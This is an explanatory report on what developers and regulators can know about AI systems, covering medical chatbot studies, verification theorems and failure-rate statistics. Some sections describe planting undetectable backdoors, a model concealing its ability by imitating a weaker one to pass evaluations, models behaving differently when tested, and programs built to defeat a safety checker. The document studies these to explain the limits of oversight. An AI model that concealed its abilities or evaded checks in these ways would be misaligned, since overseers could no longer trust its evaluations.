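# The limits of what AI developers and regulators can know about how AI systems behave and what effects they have

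## What there is to know about an AI system, and who is placed to know it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, image generators and coding assistants are computer programs that get most of their behaviour from training on large collections of examples. Programmers write the training procedure, but not the system's answers or the rules behind them. So a developer can describe exactly how it built a system and still be unable to explain why the system gave one answer rather than another, or to predict how it will respond to an untried kind of question. Regulators, companies that buy these systems and people who use them mostly know less than the developer, though each knows some things the developer does not.

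More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a ChatGPT feature that lets US users connect their medical records. The chatbot's *behaviour* is what it outputs or does in response to its inputs, and its *impact* is the change that its use causes in people, organisations or society. Some of the gaps in what is known about them would close with more work or more openness, and others may never close.

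### How training produces behaviour nobody wrote

Older medical software followed rules that people had written, such as displaying advice to call an ambulance if the patient reports chest pain and pain down the left arm. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, calls such programs transparent by design, because anyone who can read the code can work out the output from it. In machine learning, people instead supply the data, and the computer derives its own mapping from inputs to outputs.

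In a modern chatbot, that mapping is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes a number on. A weight is the strength of one connection, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is gibberish.

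The training program feeds the network some text, such as "the patient has a high", and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose it gives "fever" 2%, and "fever" is the word in the original text. The program uses calculus to work out, for each weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have raised that 2%, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error (here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word) and η sets the step size. The program repeats this over a vast body of text for weeks or months. These steps make up most of the training procedure, which contains no instructions about fevers.

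Initial training produces a *base model*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review commissioned by governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes the later stages. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which gives a numerical reward to outputs that people or automatic checks approve and makes such outputs more likely. Then they build a product around the model, with filters, web search and a chat window. The trained network is the *model* and the finished product is the *system*, so testing one does not fully test the other.

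At every stage the developer picks a target, and training finds weights that score well on it. The target only approximates what the developer wants. As Bengio and colleagues point out, predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving accurate and helpful answers. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen for their column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers grow a model's specific behaviours more than they design them.

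OpenAI documented a harmless case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After it launched the model GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, and the word had become more common still by GPT-5.4, some months later. Staff found that the "Nerdy" personality, a setting users could pick for the chatbot, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, which unintentionally favored the word too. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems.

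The habit also became more common, in nearly the same proportion, in answers without the Nerdy setting, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI's explanation is that a rewarded style can spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded, especially when the model's own answers are used as later training data. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it also had the habit when it was released.

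The investigators needed several releases to find the cause, even though they had the rewards, the training data and the live traffic, and were looking for a word that a computer can count. A tendency to reassure worried patients a little too readily would be much harder to count. The investigators traced how the habit developed, but not the steps inside the network that put the word "goblin" into a particular sentence.

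### Four things one might want to know

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he snores, wakes up tired and once fell asleep at the wheel. The chatbot advises him to see a doctor about sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep.

One might want to know the *mechanism*, the chain of computation that led from his message to that advice. Asking the chatbot for its reasons does not settle this, because its reply is another output of the same network. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, but Bengio and colleagues still consider its techniques unreliable.

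One might also want to know the chatbot's *behaviour on untested inputs*, for instance what it does if the man argues back. British researchers tested this on five free chatbots, according to Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*. They wrote seven fictional patients with signs of sleep apnoea and ran 700 conversations. In half of them the patient accepted the advice to get a medical assessment, and the chatbots kept to that advice in all 350, so a tester who wrote only cooperative patients would have found no failures. In the other half the medical facts were identical, but the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests. The chatbots kept to the advice in 225 of those 350 conversations, or 64%. For the patient who had fallen asleep at the wheel, the figure was 32%.

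*Performance in a given setting* is how often the system gets things right there. The usual measure is *accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct on a stated set of cases, and it depends on which cases are in the set. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes an independent evaluation in which the product under-triaged 52% of serious emergencies, steering people towards less urgent care than they needed. The product also told 64.8% of people who were in no danger to seek immediate care. Any single accuracy figure for it would therefore depend on how many of the test cases were emergencies.

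*Confidence* is the probability that a system, or a person judging it, assigns to an answer being correct. If a chatbot gives 100 diagnoses, each with 80% confidence, and 80 prove right, its confidence is well calibrated, even though 20 of the diagnoses are wrong.

*Impact* is what happens to the man and to everyone else because people use the chatbot. He might book an appointment that he would otherwise have put off, or one that he would have booked anyway. To find out which, researchers need to compare people who use the chatbot with people who don't. Bean and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants with a chatbot identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

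Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". VandeHei and Allen quote him in a column mostly about the insides of models, but his remark is about AI's effects, which are a separate problem. Someone could have a complete description of the network and still not know whether the man went to see a doctor.

### Who holds which information

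The developer of an AI system has by far the most information about it, including the training data, the rewards, the internal test results and the logs of conversations. The developer's staff have *white-box access*, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity, and can run experiments that outsiders cannot.

The developer can also measure things at a scale that no one else can. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced that the rate of health responses with at least one flagged factual issue had fallen by 71% in two months, in traffic of billions of messages a week. Outsiders don't have this traffic to check the figure against. A 71% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%, and neither rate would include errors that the flagging method misses.

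A company that deploys somebody else's model, such as a chain of clinics with its own patient chatbot, sees little or nothing of how the model was trained. But the clinic chain knows what instructions it gave the model, who its patients are and, often, how their cases turned out. A study of the chatbot's impact needs those outcomes, and the developer usually doesn't have them.

Regulators depend heavily on what developers choose to hand over or are required to. In the United States, government testing before release has relied on voluntary agreements; *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists five companies that have such agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Like any outsider with an account, regulators can also run *black-box tests*, which use only a system's inputs and outputs. Such tests can be quick; the emergency figures for ChatGPT Health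 came out within two months of its launch.

The user knows her own symptoms and what she did after the conversation. But she sees one exchange at a time, and she can learn almost nothing from a single exchange about how often the system makes errors. Evidence about the system's effects is therefore scattered among clinics and millions of users, and the developer could not bring it together by disclosing more.

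### What disclosure can and cannot remove

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy by companies or states, most people's lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of the learned systems.

Disclosure can remove secrecy. Walmsley discusses COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its scores have informed bail, sentencing and parole decisions in several US states. The program's maker treats the calculation as a trade secret, and publishing it would end the secrecy. Education can remedy a lack of skill, as can experts who read the disclosed material on other people's behalf, but somebody has to train and pay those experts.

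Scale and complexity can make an AI system hard to understand even without secrecy. Burrell examined a small network that reads handwritten digits and found that it did not break the task into steps a person would recognise, such as spotting a closed loop or a horizontal bar. Chatbots are many orders of magnitude larger. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but researchers who have all of them still often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

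Transparency means making information about a system available, and that information may concern its mechanism, its development and testing, or its measured performance. A demand for "transparency" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which information is wanted. Walmsley makes a simpler distinction between "functional" transparency about a system's inner workings and "outward" transparency about its relations with developers, users and the media. He thinks outward transparency may be straightforward to achieve and functional transparency often much harder.

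That seems right, but outward transparency covers both how a system was developed and how well it performs, and a reader can know one without the other. OpenAI says it works with more than 260 physicians across 60 countries on its health answers. That is information about development, and a reader who believes it still doesn't know how often the chatbot misses an emergency. Conversely, independent testers can measure and publish an error rate for a product whose training data is secret and whose mechanism nobody understands.

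People rely on a great deal of technology on those terms. Walmsley notes that people often neither want nor need to understand a technology completely, as long as it works and its hidden parts are roughly neutral ethically, politically and commercially. Medical advice does not easily meet these conditions.

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

A measured error rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for cases where pre-release test results fail to predict how useful or risky a system is in use. They attribute the gap partly to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models. Many do not measure the skill they are meant to, because multiple-choice formats let a model score well by shortcuts and some questions have leaked into training data. The gap also arises because users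 interact with a system in ways that the test's writers did not foresee. Users of the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study did poorly, but the same chatbots diagnosed 95% of the conditions when researchers typed in the full scenarios, a figure given in AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

Because tests before release do not predict AI systems' effects in use, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm in the meantime.

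The medical study illustrates the delay. It appeared in February 2026 and had tested GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.1 the previous November, so the result may be out of date. The main problem in the study was the exchange between people and chatbots, rather than the chatbots' medical knowledge. Only another trial with people can show whether newer models have fixed that problem, and its results will also be late.

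### Unknown today and unknowable

A fact about an AI system is *unknown today* if some feasible investigation would settle it, given money, access or a better method, and *unknowable* if no investigation could settle it, however well funded. Developers' claims of ignorance need sorting by this distinction. When a developer says "We cannot explain this answer," the explanation is unknown with the methods of 2026, and better interpretability might change that. A developer that says "We do not disclose our training data" is withholding information, which is different from not knowing it.

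At least one limit on what anyone can know about an AI system's impact is permanent. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a chatbot's advice, so nobody can know how the advice affected that particular person. A randomised trial can still estimate the average effect on similar people, which is what matters for most policy decisions.

How much can be known about an AI system's behaviour depends on how broad the claim is. Somebody can find out whether the present version of a chatbot would send at least 95% of 1,000 listed emergencies to hospital by running the list. Nobody will ever be able to try every possible message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^94 different messages of just 20 pieces, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. But a claim about every case can sometimes be proved without testing each one. Mathematicians do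 this for statements about all whole numbers, and computer scientists have long done it for some programs.

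## Mathematical proofs about what cannot be verified

Computer scientists can prove that a particular sorting program works on every possible list, but no procedure can settle every question about every program. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof about yes-or-no questions that concern what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for all of them.

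Rice's theorem rests on Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a hospital had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a patient's records. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs it in a sealed-off part of memory and then deletes the records. That program deletes records exactly if the computation finishes, so the checker could also be used to tell which computations finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code, loops forever if the prediction is "finishes", and stops if it is "never finishes", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

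Such programs can look ordinary. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved as of November 2026. They knew of no exception below 4 × 10^18, so a tester could run the program for years without seeing anything go wrong.

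### Fixed networks and agents with tools

Rice's theorem is about programs with no limit on memory or running time. A chatbot's network, taken by itself, has both limits. Its weights are fixed, it does a set amount of arithmetic for each word-piece, and its input has a maximum length. It therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, and running them all is logically possible but would take an impractical amount of computation.

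When a developer lets a model write and run code, save files and keep working until it finishes a task, the model and its tools can together carry out any computation, assuming unlimited disk space. Rice's theorem then applies to what they will ever do. A real machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until a state repeats. But Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some program whose length is proportional to m. For 300 bits of memory, that is about 10^90 steps.

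### Rulebooks for programs that an AI writes

Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has separate rules for allowing and refusing programs, and both require evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Suppose programs must never perform a particular operation. The number of the step at which a program performs it is enough to prove a violation, but a clean record of the first million steps does not rule out a violation at the next one. Pérez-Acle proved that no kind of finite evidence of safety exists for every safe program.

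For some requirements, no rulebook can cover all the programs that comply, and none can cover all those that don't. One example is the requirement that a program publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Two reports that match so far may later differ, and a report that seems to have stopped early may only be slow. Another example is the requirement that a program eventually answer every request. In general, a rulebook can cover all the programs that meet a requirement on visible behaviour only if a finite record of events is enough to establish that a program meets it, whatever the program does later.

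Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Any such certificate would therefore be false, so a sound rulebook cannot contain one. The search never ends, and the program is safe without a certificate. Its length is that of the rulebook's checker plus a wrapper of roughly constant size, about 940 characters for each of four simple checkers that were 64 to 409 characters long.

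If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer all these questions by running each program in isolation until the time is up. But a checker that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the limit itself, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict.

Pérez-Acle tested how often this would matter by generating 2.2 million random short programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any program length. Random instructions are a poor sample of what coding assistants write, so these rates won't apply to their code. The results still support his conclusion that the obstruction comes from programs built to defeat the checker and is rare elsewhere.

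A gatekeeper can also avoid the theorem by giving up completeness. The Linux kernel's verifier for extension programs accepts only those it can prove safe, and so rejects some safe ones. Or the gatekeeper can choose a rule that finite evidence can establish, such as "records an approval before the first write" rather than "never leaks data".

### A claim that goes further than its proof

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues for a limit that would apply even to single answers. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million repetitions of "ab" and high for a million random letters. Hasan encodes an input, the AI system's output and the policy it should obey as one string x. He proves that every sound proof system has a threshold such that, for any n above it, the system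 cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the proof system could prove, for n = 1,000,000, that a program must be more than n bits long to print some specific string x. Then a program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves this about any string, and print that string. The program needs a description of the proof system, say 10,000 bits, and about 20 bits to write down n. It would therefore print the string using roughly 10,020 bits, which contradicts the proof that the string needs more than a million.

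Hasan's theorem does not support his conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The theorem rules out proving that a case is both compliant and highly complex, because the high complexity cannot be proved, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. If the policy is that answers must stay under 500 words, a computer can certify any compliant answer by counting the words, however long and random the patient's message was. Hasan sensibly recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. If his broader conclusion were true, the proof system would have no proof to attach to many compliant outputs.

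### The cost of checking a neural network

For a fixed network, the main theorem is about how much computation verification takes. Many networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of such networks is *NP-complete*. NP-complete problems are a large family whose solutions are quick to check, but nobody knows a method for solving them that is fast in every case. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

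The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. For any 3-SAT problem, one can build a ReLU network whose inputs stand for the variables and whose output counts the conditions met. The output can reach the full count exactly when the problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

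The obvious way to verify such a network is to check each combination of on and off units separately. For any one combination, the network is a linear formula that standard software can check. But n units have 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues wrote, puts off deciding whether each unit is on or off and can skip many of these decisions. They used it on 45 networks of 300 units each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Among other things, they proved that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course. The proof covers every combination of inputs in which the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and approaching at high speed.

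Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Their developers compete each year on a shared set of tasks. In the 2026 competition, the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The aircraft tasks, some of which originally took days, now have a time limit of 116 seconds each.

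The networks are still small compared with a chatbot, which has billions or trillions of weights. The aircraft system's networks have about 13,000. The competition includes vision transformers, which share their basic design with chatbots, but the proposers reduced them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The largest network has 138 million weights and is used in 18 tasks.

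The properties are also narrow. For the vision transformers, the task is to prove that the label stays the same if no colour value in a given image changes by more than 1/255 of its range. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof covers more images than any amount of testing could, but the images are all nearly identical.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and developers can train networks that are easier to verify. One competition entry includes an image classifier trained with that aim. It labelled 83.54% of test images correctly, and for 66.04% of test images the verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the correct label. For another 6.58%, the verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. Even a completed proof can differ slightly from how the network runs, because many verifiers model networks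 using exact numbers, while computers round them. Ladner and colleagues had to hold the software version and rounding tolerance constant to get consistent results in borderline cases.

### Hidden behaviour that inspection cannot find

A network may also come from someone who wants the checker to fail. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, while the network behaves normally on all other inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no feasible black-box test detects it. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

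For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that an inspector can have the network's design, its weights and all its training data and still have no efficient way to tell whether it has a backdoor. A malicious trainer can follow the prescribed method on the prescribed data and plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that training uses.

Both results assume, as most online security does, that no efficient algorithm can solve certain cryptographic problems. The white-box result covers a particular family of simpler learning methods, not the training of chatbots. It still shows that full access to a finished model does not always let an auditor rule out hidden behaviour. An auditor who supervised the training and supplied the random numbers used in it would be better able to do so.

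*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on how well attackers can hide backdoors when they can influence training only through the labels on examples. Many of the backdoors studied in language models work this way. A training procedure that teaches the model the trigger rule is also a method for learning that rule, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. The proof assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that set off the trigger, which may be hard to get.

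### What an evaluator cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) bases a theory of testers' limits on the assumption that what an agent does with an input depends only on how the input looks to that agent. A model therefore gives the same reply to two inputs it cannot tell apart, and an evaluator gives the same mark to two replies they cannot tell apart. Each agent, human or machine, in effect divides all inputs into groups whose members look alike to it. Mathematicians call this division a *partition*.

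Mahran's worked example has twenty inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9. A judge looks only at the final answer, so it can sort the solutions only into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the judge sends the model a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

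Consider a "full reader", a model that takes in both the reasoning and the answer, and an "answer reader" that takes in only the answer and always replies with a valid solution. A "misreader" does the same as the answer reader but takes every 8 for a 3. The full reader can cooperate by sending back exactly what it received, or it can conceal its ability by replying just as the answer reader would. Over all twenty inputs the numbers of passes are:

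| Model | Judge looks only at the answer | Judge also looks at the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full reader, cooperating | 20 | 20 |
| Full reader, concealing | 20 | 10 |
| Answer reader | 20 | 10 |
| Misreader | 18 | 9 |

A model that gives the same reply to 3s and 8s cannot get a perfect score, because the judge requires a different reply for each. A perfect score therefore proves that a model can tell the ten answers apart, which establishes a minimum level of ability. But it does not show whether the model can also tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning. Asking more questions or trying harder to get the best out of the model would not help, because the judge would still accept the same replies.

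To prove the general case, let P(s) be how an input s looks to the evaluator and Q(s) be how it looks to the model. If the model distinguishes everything the evaluator does, and perhaps more, then Q(s) determines P(s), so P(s) = h(Q(s)) for some function h. Now take any weaker model whose replies depend only on what the evaluator can distinguish. Its reply to s is E(P(s)) for some function E, which equals E(h(Q(s))), so the stronger model has enough information to give the same reply. If instead the model cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, no such h exists, and a test that includes both inputs exposes the model's limitation.

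A sharper evaluator raises the floor, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The cooperating full reader can now prove that it reads the reasoning. The concealing full reader still scores the same as the answer reader because it gives the same replies. If two models give the same reply to every input, no test based on inputs and outputs can tell them apart, however clever the evaluator or long the test. Similarly, no one could tell a chess grandmaster from a beginner by her games if she always made the move that beginner would make.

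Trying to detect concealment by looking for failures can flag the wrong model. When the judge looks only at answers, a detector that flags any model with a failed test would flag the misreader, which is weak but conceals nothing, and pass the full reader, which is concealing something.

The theory addresses whether such imitation is possible, and leaves open whether a real model could or would do it. The imitator has to know how the weaker model responds and be able to compute those responses, and a single wrong response shows that the two models differ. That difference doesn't show that the stronger model is concealing anything, since an honest model unlike either one might have given the same replies. The floor also depends on the evaluator trying both members of every pair that matters, and on the model carrying no memory from one test to the next. A model that replies at random has at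 most a 1 in 4 chance of passing on two inputs it confuses, and repeated tests soon reduce that chance.

Passing the echo test also shows only that a model can tell inputs apart, which proves little about its skill, since a program that can only copy its input would pass every time. But if a model cannot tell apart two inputs that need different answers, it is certain to get at least one of them wrong.

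Evaluators can get around the result by doing more than observing behaviour. They can change the model, for instance by training it further or adding noise to its weights, or they can read a log that it cannot alter. Mahran applies the result to *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer who argues from behavioural tests alone that a model cannot help build a weapon is assuming that the model cooperated with the tests. That assumption may well be reasonable for a given model, but the developer needs other evidence for it.

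Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a similar result about the rules a model follows rather than its abilities. If a model can respond to signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests only narrows the possibilities to a class of models that would all behave this way in the tests but could follow many different policies outside them. Santos-Grueiro adds that such tests remain useful for finding violations and measuring behaviour under the conditions tested.

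### From theorems to particular systems

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has for years collected impossibility results to argue that advanced AI is unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. The theorems in this section support a weaker conclusion. Rice and Pérez-Acle show that every general checker fails on some program, and Katz and colleagues show that a checking method that is fast on every network would settle a famous open problem. Neither result shows that the system a company wants to release is among the hard cases. Aircraft rely on software despite Rice's theorem, because engineers write that software in restricted forms that they can check.

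The better argument for pessimism is that a capable AI system might deliberately write programs that are hard to check. Pérez-Acle's troublesome programs are rare among random ones but easy to construct for anyone who knows how the checker works. Their rarity is therefore much less reassuring when the system that wrote the code is itself under suspicion. A reviewer can still reject any program that comes without a proof, but this means rejecting some safe programs too.

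That burden may shrink as AI systems get better at writing proofs and proof tools. Two people at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner. A gatekeeper's demand for a proof with every program is much easier to meet when the coding assistant can write the proof too.

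Most verifiers report that a property holds without giving a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. They also make mistakes, and the tool in fourth place in the competition gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. People could then trust a result whether a person or a machine had written the verifier.

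The theorems would still hold if AI made proofs much easier to produce. If an AI system proved Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow, Pérez-Acle's example would become certifiably safe, but he could replace the conjecture with another open problem. For networks, an input that breaks a rule is short and easy to check, but a proof that no such input exists may be astronomically long, and a better prover can't shorten it if no shorter proof exists. A proof about a model's replies also wouldn't reveal an ability that the model never shows.

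### What a proof has to state

A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves, and nobody has one for most of what people want from AI systems. Researchers call this the *specification problem*. The aircraft networks are unusual because their inputs are five numbers with physical meanings, so "close and on a collision course" can be written as a few inequalities. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in his theorems is a specified event and not a model of harm, so a program can avoid the event and still do harm in some other way.

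One benchmark in the competition comes close to a medical chatbot. Its proposers used a language model to turn each sentence, for example a medical question, into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network with about 4,000 weights then classifies. For each sentence, they generated variants with typos, swapped words or different phrasing, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box containing them all. A verifier can prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But the proof doesn't show that the next patient's wording will fall inside the box, or that everything inside it means the same thing. Both depend on the language model that produced the numbers, which nobody has verified.

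An AI system's permissions are easier to define precisely than good advice. A developer can specify which files an agent may open, or require a recorded approval before it sends a payment, and ordinary software around the model can enforce these rules without any theorem about the network. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must advise a medical assessment whenever a patient describes signs of sleep apnoea, because somebody would have to define what counts as describing the signs in every possible message. If another neural network supplies the definition, its mistakes carry over into the proof. A proof about the chatbot's outputs also cannot guarantee that the patient will follow the advice.

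## How much testing it takes to support a claim about failure rates

Even if nobody can prove that a chatbot always gives safe advice, a developer can test it many times and count the failures. Suppose 300 test conversations produce none. The failure rate may still be above zero, since a chatbot that fails on average once in 1,000 conversations has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure. But the result does limit how high the rate could plausibly be.

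### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If n trials produce no failures, statisticians rule out "with 95% confidence" any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the highest value is about 3/n. This result is known as the *rule of three*.

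Running 30,000 trials without a failure supports the claim that a chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. In a service with a billion conversations a day, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean almost 100,000 failures a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Failures a day this allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
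| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A higher confidence level requires comparatively little extra testing. Going from 95% to 99% confidence changes the 3 in the formula to 4.6. A single failure during the tests has a similar effect, changing the 3 to about 4.7 at 95% confidence.

Independent trials are harder to get. If the 350 conversations with cooperative patients in the sleep apnoea study had been independent, the absence of failures would put the failure rate for such conversations below 0.9%. But they involved only seven fictional patients. If the chatbots' advice depends mainly on who the patient is, the conversations were closer to seven trials. Even if those seven had been a random sample of patients, finding no failures would be compatible with the chatbots failing with 35% of patients.

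The person or program that grades the answers also has to recognise each failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for much lower rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10^−9 per hour). Even at that rate, the paper points out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The official figure left out software faults, an exemption Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable. They asked what it would take to show that software meets such a standard.

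By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours of operation without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

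Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell below 0.1% of inputs after six fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and take a long time to find.

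Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. If a tester starts out knowing nothing about a system and it runs for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for at least another t hours without failing. A thousand hours of testing without a failure is therefore little evidence about the next million, unless the tester already had good reason to trust the system. Aircraft engineers get such reasons from simple designs and from small changes to older designs with long records, though Littlewood and Strigini thought these gave weaker support for software than for hardware.

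Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

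The same applies to chatbots, which are much easier to test in bulk than aircraft. A developer can run thousands of copies in parallel, and a large company could easily run three million test conversations. Three billion would be only three days' traffic for the service in the table. Grading the conversations reliably would be harder than running them, and so would making the test questions resemble what users will ask.

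Testers also need to define what they are counting. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case did not define severe harm, so the outside reviewers had to supply their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion.

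A record of testing without failures also applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini noted that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. AI developers replace their models every few months, which changes far more than a bug fix does.

### The miles it takes to compare cars with drivers

Self-driving cars have an easier target, because human drivers have fatal crashes much more often than once in a billion hours. The US rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied the question in 2016. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

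Showing an improvement takes longer. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles of driving to show that they were safer. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and 44 with driverless cars, a difference only just large enough to rule out chance.

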